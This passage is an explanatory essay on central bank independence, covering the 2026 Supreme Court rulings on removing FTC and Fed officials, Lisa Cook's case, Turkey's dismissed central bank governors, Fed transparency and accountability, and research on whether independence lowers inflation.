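Slaughter argued that Congress may place reasonable limits on dismissal. She did not claim that the FTC lacked executive power. Roberts thought her reasonableness test would allow Congress to put the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, beyond the president's control. In a dissent quoted by Talking Points Memo, Justice Sotomayor wrote that "neither the People, nor Congress, nor the Constitution" had given presidents the power they gained from the ruling.

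The ruling affects many agencies besides the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies after 1935, including those that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, on the assumption that they would have some independence. The *Slaughter* majority did not decide whether the Fed was different. A different majority, of five justices, answered that question in a separate case the same day.

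### Why Cook kept her job

On 20 August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Fed governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had taken out mortgages on homes in Michigan and Georgia two weeks apart and described each home as her main residence. Loans for main residences often carry lower interest rates. Less than half an hour after the director posted the accusation online, Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook denies the accusation. She sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

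In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The government had argued that courts could not review a president's finding of cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough, and that courts could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit. Roberts thought that accepting any of these arguments would effectively let presidents dismiss governors at will. Under the last argument, for instance, a president could remove a governor for an absurd reason and benefit from the vacancy until the lawsuit ended.

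The majority also rejected Cook's definition of cause, which covered little more than poor performance in office. It set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts should ask whether the misconduct makes the governor unfit for the post, or whether the president merely wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext for dismissal, and governors would know this when they voted.

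The Court ruled for Cook on procedural grounds and did not decide whether her alleged fraud would meet this threshold. Roberts relied on cases from 1901 and 1903, under which an officer with a fixed term is entitled to notice and a hearing before removal. The hearing can be brief and entirely in writing. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, but a social media post demanding her resignation gave her none of these.

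### The argument from history

The government had accepted that the Fed's protection from dismissal was constitutional, but Justice Thomas had not, and the majority answered him mainly with history. Private stockholders chose most of the directors of the early national banks, including 20 of the Second Bank's 25. Roberts argued that the founders had deliberately kept presidents away from the currency. After Jackson ended the Second Bank, the country had no central bank for almost 80 years and went through repeated panics. The panic of 1907 brought down about 130 banks and 2,000 firms. In Roberts's view, the Fed continues the early banks' tradition, although it is much more powerful than they were.

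Thomas replied that the early banks had no government power to protect, since they did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as lenders of last resort. He traced the Fed to Paul Warburg, a German-born banker who admired Germany's central bank, and to President Wilson, who insisted on adding a government board. That board can fine banks up to $1 million a day and ban people from working in banking, which are executive powers under the test in *Slaughter*. Roberts answered that the tradition need not be "trapped in amber".

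This answer explains why a modern central bank may be larger than its predecessors, but is less convincing about who runs it. The president appointed the Second Bank's other five directors and could remove them. Presidents also appoint all of the Fed's governors, who therefore resemble those five more than they resemble the private directors, so the historical parallel fits the regional Reserve Banks better than the board in Washington.

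Justice Barrett joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She thought the Court should not have ruled on an issue that neither side had argued, and certainly not in a few paragraphs. She also objected that the district court's order barred the president from dismissing Cook over the mortgages even after a fair hearing. The majority read the order as blocking only the first attempt.

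Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, also wanted a narrower decision. He would have let the dismissal take effect for now because he thought the lower courts were wrong to hold that cause covers only conduct in office and that Cook's post was a kind of property that the Constitution protects.

Kavanaugh argued for settling the issue on practical grounds. If the Court had said nothing about the Fed after *Slaughter*, people would have wondered whether the president could dismiss several governors at once, and he thought even temporary doubt could cause economic turmoil. He may well be right, but this is a reason to answer the question quickly and does not supply the legal principle that Barrett found missing.

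The majority could have distinguished the Fed by its function. When the Fed buys bonds or pays interest on reserves, it trades with banks rather than enforcing a law against them, so monetary policy might not count as executive power under *Slaughter*. But that argument would not cover the Fed's power to fine banks, and the majority wanted to protect the Fed as it stands. The only limit the majority set, in a footnote, concerns regulatory powers that Congress might add later.

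Neither majority treated technical skill as a reason for protection. In 1935 the Court had praised the FTC for "the trained judgment of a body of experts", but this did not preserve the commission's protection in 2026. The exception for the Fed rests on the history of central banking and the special role of money. Roberts repeated Hamilton's warning about suspicions of political control, and added that governments often prefer short-term gains to long-term growth.

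His second point is close to the commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott described. But they found the same problem in patents and in taxes on savings, and *Slaughter* makes no exception for the agencies that handle those. Under these rulings, an official who used an AI system to set market rules could not claim protection from dismissal on the grounds that the system did the job better than people. The case for protecting a system would be stronger if it set interest rates, but only because of that function.

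### The second attempt to remove Cook

The Court had noted that Trump could try again to dismiss Cook if he followed a proper procedure. By early August 2026 the White House had demanded a response from her, ABC News reported in *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court* (2026). On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to advise whether there was cause to dismiss her. President Taft had convened a panel of the same name before dismissing two customs officials, and the Court had cited it as an example of a procedure that went beyond what the law requires.

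The committee's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labor secretary. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). They said she could not attend a hearing in early November because of meetings in Europe. The committee warned that it might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. On 6 November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks*, 2026).

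On 17 November Cook refused to attend a hearing rescheduled for 14 December. Her lawyer described the panel as a façade for a decision the White House had already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The new date comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In early December Cook was still a governor. Prosecutors had not charged her with any crime, and the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether the accusation amounts to cause for dismissal.

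The right to a hearing has delayed her dismissal, but it leaves the decision with a president who has already tried to fire her and has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. If he tries again, her protection will depend on whether judges are willing to find his stated reason a pretext. The long term meant to protect her also makes her seat more valuable, because a successor could hold it until 2038.

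Governments can also pressure central bankers without dismissing them. Rugaber reports that earlier in 2026 the Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over brief testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case.

### Turkey's dismissed governors

Turkey shows that formal protection can be worth little. After a financial crisis in 2001, it passed a central bank law much like those in western Europe. The law made price stability the bank's main goal, let the bank choose its own instruments and banned it from lending to the treasury. The governor had a five-year term, and the government could end it early only on narrow grounds. In 2018, as Turkey moved to a presidential system, decrees gave President Erdoğan sole power to appoint the governor and shortened the term to four years.

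Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Governor Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019. He said openly that he had told Çetinkaya to cut rates and Çetinkaya had not. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut rates sharply and lost the job in November 2020 after the lira fell. His successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main rate to 19 percent in March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened.

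In October 2021 Erdoğan also removed three members of the bank's rate-setting committee. By the end of that year the bank had cut its main rate to 14 percent, although inflation was rising. Official inflation reached about 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices contributed, but inflation was far lower in most other countries that faced the same shock.

Economists distinguish legal independence, which is set out in statute, from actual independence, which depends on whether governments obey the statute and whether anyone can force them to. The 2018 decrees had weakened Turkey's law, but the bank still had a legal mandate for stable prices and a ban on lending to the treasury when Erdoğan dismissed three governors in under two years. None of them returned to office. Cook has kept her vote because a district judge ruled in her favor within two weeks of her filing suit, and the Fed obeyed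 the order.

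## Hearings, published reasons and other forms of accountability

Officials whom politicians cannot dismiss over interest rates may still have to justify the rates they set. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens wrote that an official is accountable to an overseer if the official must explain and justify their actions, the overseer can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Bovens thought the possibility of consequences distinguished accountability from merely providing information. Since the 1990s, central banks have disclosed much more information, but the consequences officials face for bad decisions have changed far less.

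### What central banks publish

Until 1994 the Federal Reserve did not announce its interest rate decisions, and traders had to work them out from market movements. Its first announcement, on 4 February 1994, was a rate rise that investors had not expected, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4 percent that day, according to ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026). The Fed now releases minutes three weeks after each decision, according to its *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* page. The Bank of England used to take two weeks, but The Independent reported in 2014 that it would start releasing minutes on the day of the decision.

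| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the discussion | After three weeks | Same day | After four weeks |
| Votes by name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transcript | After five years | After eight years, decision meeting only | No |
| Forecasts | Committee members' own, quarterly; staff forecasts after five years | Quarterly | Staff forecasts, quarterly |
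| Regular hearings | Chair, twice a year | Governor and other committee members, several times a year | President, four times a year |

American law requires only some of the ways the Fed accounts for its decisions. The Fed must keep a record of its votes and the reasons for them, and its chair must report to Congress twice a year. The statement after each meeting, the press conferences and the members' forecasts are voluntary, so the Fed can stop them without anyone's approval.

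Publishing each member's vote lets outsiders follow a disagreement as it develops. In April 2026 four members of the Fed's committee dissented, the most since October 1992 (Axios, *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades*, 2026). One wanted a rate cut. The other three, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, accepted the decision but objected to wording that hinted at future cuts. In July the same three voted to raise rates by a quarter of a point (Federal Reserve minutes, 2026), and in September the committee did so. A legislator could now ask the nine members who voted to wait in July what they gained by waiting.

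Inflation two years from now is a poor test of today's decision, so Svensson's 1996 paper proposed judging a central bank by its own forecast instead. If the bank expects inflation of 3 percent in two years, has a target of 2 percent and leaves interest rates alone, an overseer can immediately ask why. However, the bank writes the forecast and could adjust it to suit the decision. The Fed's staff forecasts would be a useful check, but the Fed keeps them secret for five years. According to Koroes (2026), *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, former Richmond Fed economist Robert Hetzel wants the Fed to publish these forecasts and its meeting transcripts sooner.

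### What the transcripts did to the Fed's debates

The Fed has taped its rate-setting meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Committee members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Alan Greenspan disclosed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for all future ones. Researchers can compare meetings at which members thought they were speaking privately with meetings at which they knew the transcripts would be published.

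Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Ellen Meade and David Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They looked at whether members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate in discussion, because formal votes conceal most disagreement. Meade had earlier found that in meetings from 1989 to 1997, members disagreed about 30 percent of the time when they spoke and about 7.5 percent when they voted. She and Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement once they knew about the transcripts.

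Formal dissents also became rarer, though mainly among the governors in Washington. Calomiris (2020) cites counts showing that governors dissented 208 times and regional Reserve Bank presidents 241 times from 1957 to 2013. The presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents from 1994 onwards, so governors went from five or six dissents a year to one every five years. Publication alone cannot explain the governors' decline in dissents, since the presidents' words went into the same transcripts. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, where no transcript records them.

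Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, pointed out that publication could also improve a committee's work. People who expect others to judge their expertise have a reason to prepare better, which economists call the discipline effect. But they may also avoid standing out in case they alone turn out to be wrong (the conformity effect).

Both effects should be stronger for newcomers. In a standard model by Bengt Holmström, outsiders judging someone's ability give new evidence a weight of h/(r + h), where h is the precision of the new evidence and r is the precision of what they already know. If publication raises h from 1 to 2, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.67 for a newcomer with r = 1, but only from 0.1 to 0.18 for a veteran with r = 9, so the veteran has less reason to change.

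Hansen and his co-authors used this difference to separate the effect of publication from changes in the economy, which also affect what a committee talks about. They used software to sort the transcripts into topics and compared how much newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. In the first part of each meeting, on the state of the economy, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics, which suggests better preparation. In the second part, on setting interest rates, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

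Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring how much other members, and Greenspan in particular, later took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993. They conclude that the discipline effect was at least as important as the conformity effect.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the two effects, because colleagues may take up a topic without making a better decision about interest rates. Comparing new and experienced members also cannot detect effects that publication had on both equally, such as making the whole meeting stiffer. Members' remarks did become more scripted and less interactive overall. The two effects depend on people caring about their reputations, so the study is a poor guide to how publication would affect an AI policymaker.

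Britain tried to get the benefits of publishing transcripts without the harm. In 2014 a parliamentary committee asked why the Bank of England did not publish them, and the Bank commissioned a review from Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. According to the LSE, Warsh relied on research by Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, who had used text analysis to study the Fed's debates and congressional hearings. Warsh recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day of its meetings, when members tried out ideas about the economy, and publish transcripts of the second, when they argued for a decision. The Bank agreed. The findings of Hansen and colleagues cast doubt on this choice, since preparation improved in the part of the meeting that Warsh wanted to keep private and conformity increased in the part he wanted to publish.

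Meade, who later advised the Fed's board, is not sure that the American meetings need fixing. In an interview with Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, she accepted that members interrupt each other less and read from prepared remarks, but said they can still debate that way. She would not shorten the five-year delay in publishing transcripts.

### Questions from legislators

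At a hearing, legislators can press for reasons that a central bank left out of its published account. Who answers depends on the country. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee are individually accountable to Parliament, so a member who voted with the minority can expect to defend that vote in person. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee answers as a body, usually through its chair.

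*Central banks in parliaments* (2020), by Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet, used text analysis to study hearings of the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed from 1999 to 2019. Each bank's legal objectives best predicted the topics of its hearings. Hearings focused less on price stability when unemployment was high, and their tone was more negative when inflation was further from the bank's target.

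Legislators therefore seem to ask about the job they delegated, and to complain more when it goes badly. But word counts cannot show whether the questions were good or whether the answers changed later decisions. Hearings also cover many subjects besides monetary policy, and those have led to the clearest consequences. Charlotte Hogg resigned as a deputy governor of the Bank of England in March 2017 after a parliamentary committee criticised her failure to disclose that her brother worked at Barclays. The Justice Department's failed attempt to investigate Jerome Powell began with his testimony about a building renovation.

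### Why explanations make policy work better

Published reasons would be useful to a central bank even if no legislator read them. Economists call the way a bank responds to events its reaction function, and the Taylor rule is a simple example. Suppose everyone knows that the bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. A report then shows that inflation is one point higher than people thought, and they expect this to last a year. They will expect the policy rate to be 1.5 points higher for half of the next two years. The two-year interest rate therefore rises by about 0.75 points that day, and mortgages become more expensive before the bank has met.

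If people do not know a central bank's reaction function, meaning the conditions that would make it raise or cut rates, they wait to see what the bank does, which adds to an already long delay. Curtis Dubay, chief economist of the US Chamber of Commerce, makes this argument in *Businesses want Transparency and Openness from the Fed* (2026), saying that businesses see the Fed as a "black box" and want to know those conditions. A stated reaction function would also help legislators, because they could compare it with what the bank later did.

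A reaction function is different from forward guidance, in which a central bank indicates where it expects to set rates. Forward guidance such as "We expect to raise rates twice this year" may be out of date within a month, while a reaction function such as "We raise rates when inflation rises" remains true whatever happens next. Hammack, who heads the Cleveland Fed, drew this distinction in October 2026, according to Central Banking's *Hammack* (2026).

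### The case for saying less

Forward guidance can turn into a promise that the central bank regrets. In September 2020 the Fed said it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2 percent and was on course to go moderately higher. American consumer price inflation was about 7 percent by the end of 2021, but the Fed did not raise rates until March 2022. Critics blame the delay partly on the guidance, though the Fed also misjudged how long the inflation would last.

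In 2002 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that traders trying to guess what other traders will do may rely too heavily on a public announcement and neglect their own information. If the announcement is wrong, they all make the same mistake. Svensson replied that, even in this model, an announcement is worse than silence only if it is much less accurate than the traders' own information. Central banks employ hundreds of economists, so their account of the economy will rarely be that inaccurate, but their forecasts of their own interest rates may be, since these have often been poor.

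Warsh also worries that a central bank that talks too much loses a source of information. Market prices combine many people's judgements about inflation and growth. If traders spend their time interpreting the bank's hints, prices mostly reflect the bank's own opinion.

### The Fed under Warsh

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026 and acted on this view at his first meeting. The committee cut its statement from 341 words in April to 132 in June and removed the forward guidance. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), he said markets work best when they react to data and less well when they try to guess the Fed's reaction. He called market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and said the Fed was "being blind to it" when prices only reflected its own words.

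Warsh also declined to submit an interest rate forecast. The other 18 officials did, and half of them expected a higher rate by the end of the year. When a reporter pointed out that markets were already treating these forecasts as guidance, Warsh replied that his colleagues had written them in pencil, with big erasers.

Warsh could have explained his reaction function even after giving up forward guidance, but he did not. When a reporter asked what principles guided it, he warned that his answer would be "very unsatisfactory" and talked about earning credibility by keeping promises. The two-year government borrowing rate rose from 4.05 percent before the meeting to 4.16 percent the next day. Krishna Guha, a former communications official at the New York Fed, thought the press conference had greatly amplified the reaction because Warsh stressed inflation without discussing strategy, the Miami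 Herald reported. A single day's trading is weak evidence, however. George Pearkes, a market strategist, told the Associated Press that less guidance might add only about a quarter of a point to mortgage rates.

Warsh later gave a partial answer at a conference in August, where he set out a "standard for action", that the Fed must be confident inflation is moving towards its target "clearly and at sufficient speed". In September he explained the quarter-point rise by saying that inflation had not met this standard, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). People can tell from this standard what the Fed is looking for, but without figures for speed or confidence, a legislator would find it hard to show that the Fed had broken it.

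Traders anticipated the Fed's latest rate rise with very little guidance from the chair. According to the minutes of the July meeting, various officials thought borrowing conditions had tightened since June, partly because traders expected higher rates before long. The Fed raised rates seven weeks later. Supporters of openness want this kind of early adjustment. However, traders did have forecasts and speeches from other officials. Campbell (2026), in *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits*, found that Fed officials other than the chair have been speaking more and more often for decades.

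On 28 October Warsh announced that the committee would also vote on rates less often. It will still meet eight times a year, but one meeting in 2027 and, he expects, two in 2028 will deal only with strategy. In the Federal Reserve's October transcript, he said officials needed time for "thinking anew about big questions" as well as following recent data. He had told the committee in July that longer gaps between decisions would let more information accumulate. Serving officials largely seem to support the change, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

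Several former officials object to combining fewer votes with less explanation. William English, who ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, said a committee that meets very often can explain less because its next decision is never far away, but "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter." Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, argued that clearer signals would help the Fed avoid sudden large moves, because markets cannot prepare for worries that officials keep to themselves. Esther George, who led the Kansas City Fed, thought the way the Fed decides mattered more than the timing, but said the committee was struggling to explain its message.

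Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, explains why rate changes may become larger if the Fed votes less often. The interest rate that suits the economy changes between meetings, so a longer gap leaves more to correct. If rates had to rise by 2 points in a year, eight quarter-point rises would be enough, but with six votes at least one rise would have to be bigger. Gerlach expects more volatility around each meeting and more attention to speeches in between, which is the opposite of what Warsh wants. But he considers the change modest, since the Fed could still change rates at a strategy meeting if it had to.

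The specific loss for accountability is that by 2028 each member will have to take a public position two fewer times a year, because the Fed does not expect to hold a rate vote or issue a policy statement at the strategy meetings. Strategy may matter more than any single vote, and Dubay hopes the new meetings will make the Fed more open, but that depends on what it publishes about them. Congress has little say in the calendar unless it changes the law, which requires only four meetings a year.

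### Which tools have consequences

Britain's open letters come closest to an automatic penalty. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write to the Chancellor to explain why, what the Bank is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. The governor must write again three months later if inflation is still outside that range. The national statistics office compiles the figure, so the Bank cannot avoid the letter by using its own measure of underlying inflation, as New Zealand's central bank did in 1995.

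The first letter came in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent. Andrew Bailey wrote several when inflation rose above 10 percent in 2022, and he remained governor. A bank that must write these letters has to explain itself when it would least like to, but the only penalty is embarrassment. If Persson and Tabellini are right that central bankers care more about their reputations than about money, embarrassment may still influence them, though the effect would be hard to measure.

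Reappointment affects people's careers more directly. After the financial crisis, the Senate confirmed Ben Bernanke for a second term as Fed chair by 70 votes to 30, with more opposition than any previous chair had faced. But reappointment depends only loosely on how well a chair has met the mandate. President Trump replaced Janet Yellen in 2018 after one term, when unemployment was 4.1 percent and inflation was slightly below target. ECB board members serve a single long term, which protects them from political pressure but also means that nobody can punish them by refusing a second one.

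Parliamentary committees usually have less power over appointments than the US Senate. In 2000 the House of Commons Treasury Committee opposed Christopher Allsopp's appointment to the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, but the Chancellor appointed him anyway.

A legislature's strongest sanction is to change the law. In 2010, after the Fed had rescued individual financial firms, Congress banned such rescues and required the Treasury secretary to approve emergency lending. The law restricted the Fed, but its officials kept their jobs. Changing the law is also a slow and blunt way to respond to a mistaken interest rate. The European Parliament doesn't have even this power over the ECB, because only the member states can change the bank's mandate. Its hearings can therefore do little more than provide information and embarrass officials.

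A credible threat of legislation can be enough to make a central bank disclose more. In 1993 Henry González, who chaired the House Banking Committee, proposed a law that would have made the Fed publish transcripts of its policy meetings within 60 days. Congress never passed it, but the Fed began publishing the transcripts anyway, with a five-year delay that it chose itself.

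## Whether independence lowers inflation: the evidence

If governments are tempted to inflate, countries that don't let them set interest rates should have lower inflation. To test this, economists first had to measure central bank independence. Most began with the laws governing central banks, because anyone can read them.

### What goes into an independence score

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) built the index that most later researchers have used or adapted. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from the 1950s to the 1980s and scored each on 16 criteria, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). Limits on lending to the government make up half of the total score. The governor's appointment and tenure count for 20 percent, and the bank's objectives and its role in making policy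 count for 15 percent each.

These weights have some odd effects. A law that lets the government dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83 on dismissal, and a law that allows dismissal at will scores 0. But dismissal is only one of four items about the governor, so losing this protection lowers a country's total by just 0.04. Adding an employment goal to a bank whose only goal was stable prices lowers the total by 0.06, although politicians gain no new power over the bank. The index therefore combines a bank's freedom from government with what Rogoff called conservatism.

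Practice may also differ from the law. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor. They thought that more than about one change every four or five years suggested that a central bank was not independent. Low turnover is harder to interpret, because a governor who always obeys the government may stay for decades.

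| Country | Legal score, 1980s | Changes of governor per year, 1980s | Average inflation, 1980s (percent, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.4 | 51 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 320 |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0 | 38 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |

Newer indices cover more countries and more of the law. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) applies the 1992 scoring to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. It identifies 426 reforms affecting independence, of which 345 raised the score and 74 lowered it. The countries missing from earlier datasets tended to have less independent central banks, so earlier researchers may have overestimated how far independence had spread. Romelli (2024) covers 155 countries and adds criteria on the bank's finances and its legal duty to report on its targets.

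Experts can still disagree about how independent a bank is. Garriga's scores have a correlation of 0.75 with Romelli's. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, found striking differences between indices for some central banks, although most of the indices are based on the 1992 index.

### The early correlations

In 1991 Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini compared 18 rich countries from 1950 to 1989. They gave each central bank separate scores for political independence (its freedom to pursue its goals without government interference) and economic independence (its freedom to use its instruments). Inflation tended to be lower where central banks were more independent.

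Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers built on this work two years later, using data on 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, compared with 7.6 percent in New Zealand and 8.5 percent in Spain, which had the least independent. Growth was neither slower nor less steady in the countries with independent banks, so low inflation did not seem to have hurt their economies.

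The result for average growth fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which discretion gains no extra output. The result for the steadiness of growth is more surprising, because in Rogoff's theory output varies more under a conservative central banker. Perhaps politicians who control interest rates cause booms and recessions of their own, which would offset the difference. Sixteen countries may also be too few to show the difference.

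Later data do not settle whether independence raises unemployment. In Garriga's full sample, countries with higher independence scores had lower unemployment the following year. When she restricted her data to the countries and years in two of the older datasets, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. She presents these figures as a warning about incomplete samples, not as a test of cause and effect.

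Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In those countries, an independence score 0.5 higher, about the gap between Norway and West Germany, was associated with inflation about 3 percentage points lower. Limits on lending to the government accounted for this result. Scores for the governor's tenure, the bank's objectives and control of policy made no significant difference, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 21 countries. The early evidence for legal independence therefore mainly supports stopping governments from borrowing from the central bank.

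In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors helped to explain inflation, but scores for legal independence did not. On the 1992 estimates, a country with 10 percent inflation and a new governor every five years would have about 30 percent inflation if it changed governors every 17 months. Inflation also causes some of the turnover, because a government may dismiss a governor for failing to control prices. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted high inflation in the next, and that high inflation also predicted high turnover.

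### Does something else cause both?

Adam Posen, then an economist at the New York Fed, argued in the mid-1990s that these correlations might have little to do with central banks. Inflation harms lenders, so banks and other financial firms usually oppose it. Where they have political influence, they can press the government to keep inflation low and to protect the central bank. Posen found that a measure of this influence predicted inflation, and that legal independence added little to the prediction once he accounted for that influence. Other economists questioned his measure, which relied on indirect signs of influence such as whether a country had a federal system.

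The same argument applies to the wider public. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have punished any government that let prices rise, whatever the Bundesbank's legal status. A country that copied the Bundesbank's law would not have voters with those memories.

In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron tested a longer list of explanations for inflation, using data from several dozen countries. After they controlled for each country's imports, government debt and past inflation, central bank independence was relatively unimportant. Controlling for past inflation is debatable, however, because if an independent bank had kept inflation low for decades, this control would hide part of its effect.

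Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan published a meta-analysis of 59 studies in 2010. They found that researchers had been more likely to publish results that favoured independence, but that a real effect on inflation remained after correcting for this. In a companion study of more than 100 countries, they let the effect vary by country and found it significant in only a minority.

Studies that follow countries through reforms can rule out some rival explanations, because a country's history and culture change slowly. But Garriga counts 142 reforms in the 1990s, when inflation was falling almost everywhere, so simply comparing inflation before and after a reform would give the new laws too much credit. In *Central bank independence – why it matters* (2026), Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel cites work by Itai Agur, which found that reforms in advanced economies tended to precede falls in inflation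 rather than follow them. This makes it less likely that countries granted independence only after inflation had already fallen. However, a government determined to reduce inflation might change the law first and then take other measures that did more to lower it.

Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors found in 2008 that reforms worked best in countries with moderate checks on their rulers. Governments facing weak checks could ignore the new law, and countries with strong checks already had reasonably good policy. Nagel concludes from the whole literature that independence does lower inflation, but by less than the early correlations suggested, and only where governments respect it and the public supports it. As the head of an independent central bank, he has an interest in this conclusion, but it fairly summarizes the studies he cites.

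### Measuring political pressure directly

Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, measured government interference directly. She searched regular country reports by two business research firms for signs that a government was pressing its central bank, and recorded whether the bank gave in. Of 118 central banks, 39 percent faced pressure at least once between 2010 and 2019. Strong laws did not prevent this pressure. For example, Turkey's central bank law ranked in about the top tenth for independence, but the bank was under pressure in 60 percent of quarters.

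Inflation tended to rise after a central bank came under political pressure, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people may expect the bank to give in eventually, and so raise prices and wages. Her data cannot rule out other explanations. For example, a government in a currency crisis may attack its central bank when inflation is about to rise anyway.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They used news reports to identify the politically motivated changes, then compared what happened after those changes were announced with what happened elsewhere, allowing for earlier economic trends. After a politically motivated change, short-term interest rates fell, and inflation and growth rose.

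When the new governor favoured unconventional tools and close cooperation with the finance ministry, forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by one percentage point more than in comparable cases. They did not change these expectations when the governor was orthodox. This difference supports Rogoff's emphasis on whom a government appoints.

However, some political replacements have motives other than getting easier money. The classification includes Argentina's changes of governor in 2015 and 2023, when new presidents who had promised to reduce inflation appointed their own governors. Including such cases probably makes the measured effect of pressure for lower rates smaller than the true effect.

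### Nixon's telephone calls and meetings

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials in American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. A president may call the Fed's chair to ask for advice in a recession, so contacts alone do not amount to pressure.

To separate the two, Drechsel used a statistical model of quarterly data to look for events in which contacts and prices rose while interest rates fell. He also required such an event to explain most of the jump in contacts in late 1971, when Nixon was pressing Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair, to ease policy before the 1972 election, and Burns reportedly gave in.

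Drechsel estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter lower the interest rate by one percentage point at first and raise the price level by about 4 percent after several years. Six months of pressure at half the level Nixon applied would raise prices by about 7 percent over a decade. He finds little sign of higher output and no effect on unemployment, so a president who presses for a boom may raise prices without getting one.

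The method assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so only the size and persistence of the increase are findings. It also relies heavily on one episode. Commenting on an earlier version in *Discussion*, Handlan (2024) pointed out that the 1970s had many other inflationary shocks, such as Nixon's decision in August 1971 to end the dollar's convertibility into gold. Drechsel checked this by looking for a general inflationary shock in 1971 without using the contacts, and found only a brief rise in prices. He got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

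Drechsel disagrees with Bolhuis and colleagues about whether political interference raises output. Fast growth in the months after a governor's dismissal is compatible with no gain in output over several years, as Barro and Gordon's model would predict.

### How markets react to attacks on the Fed

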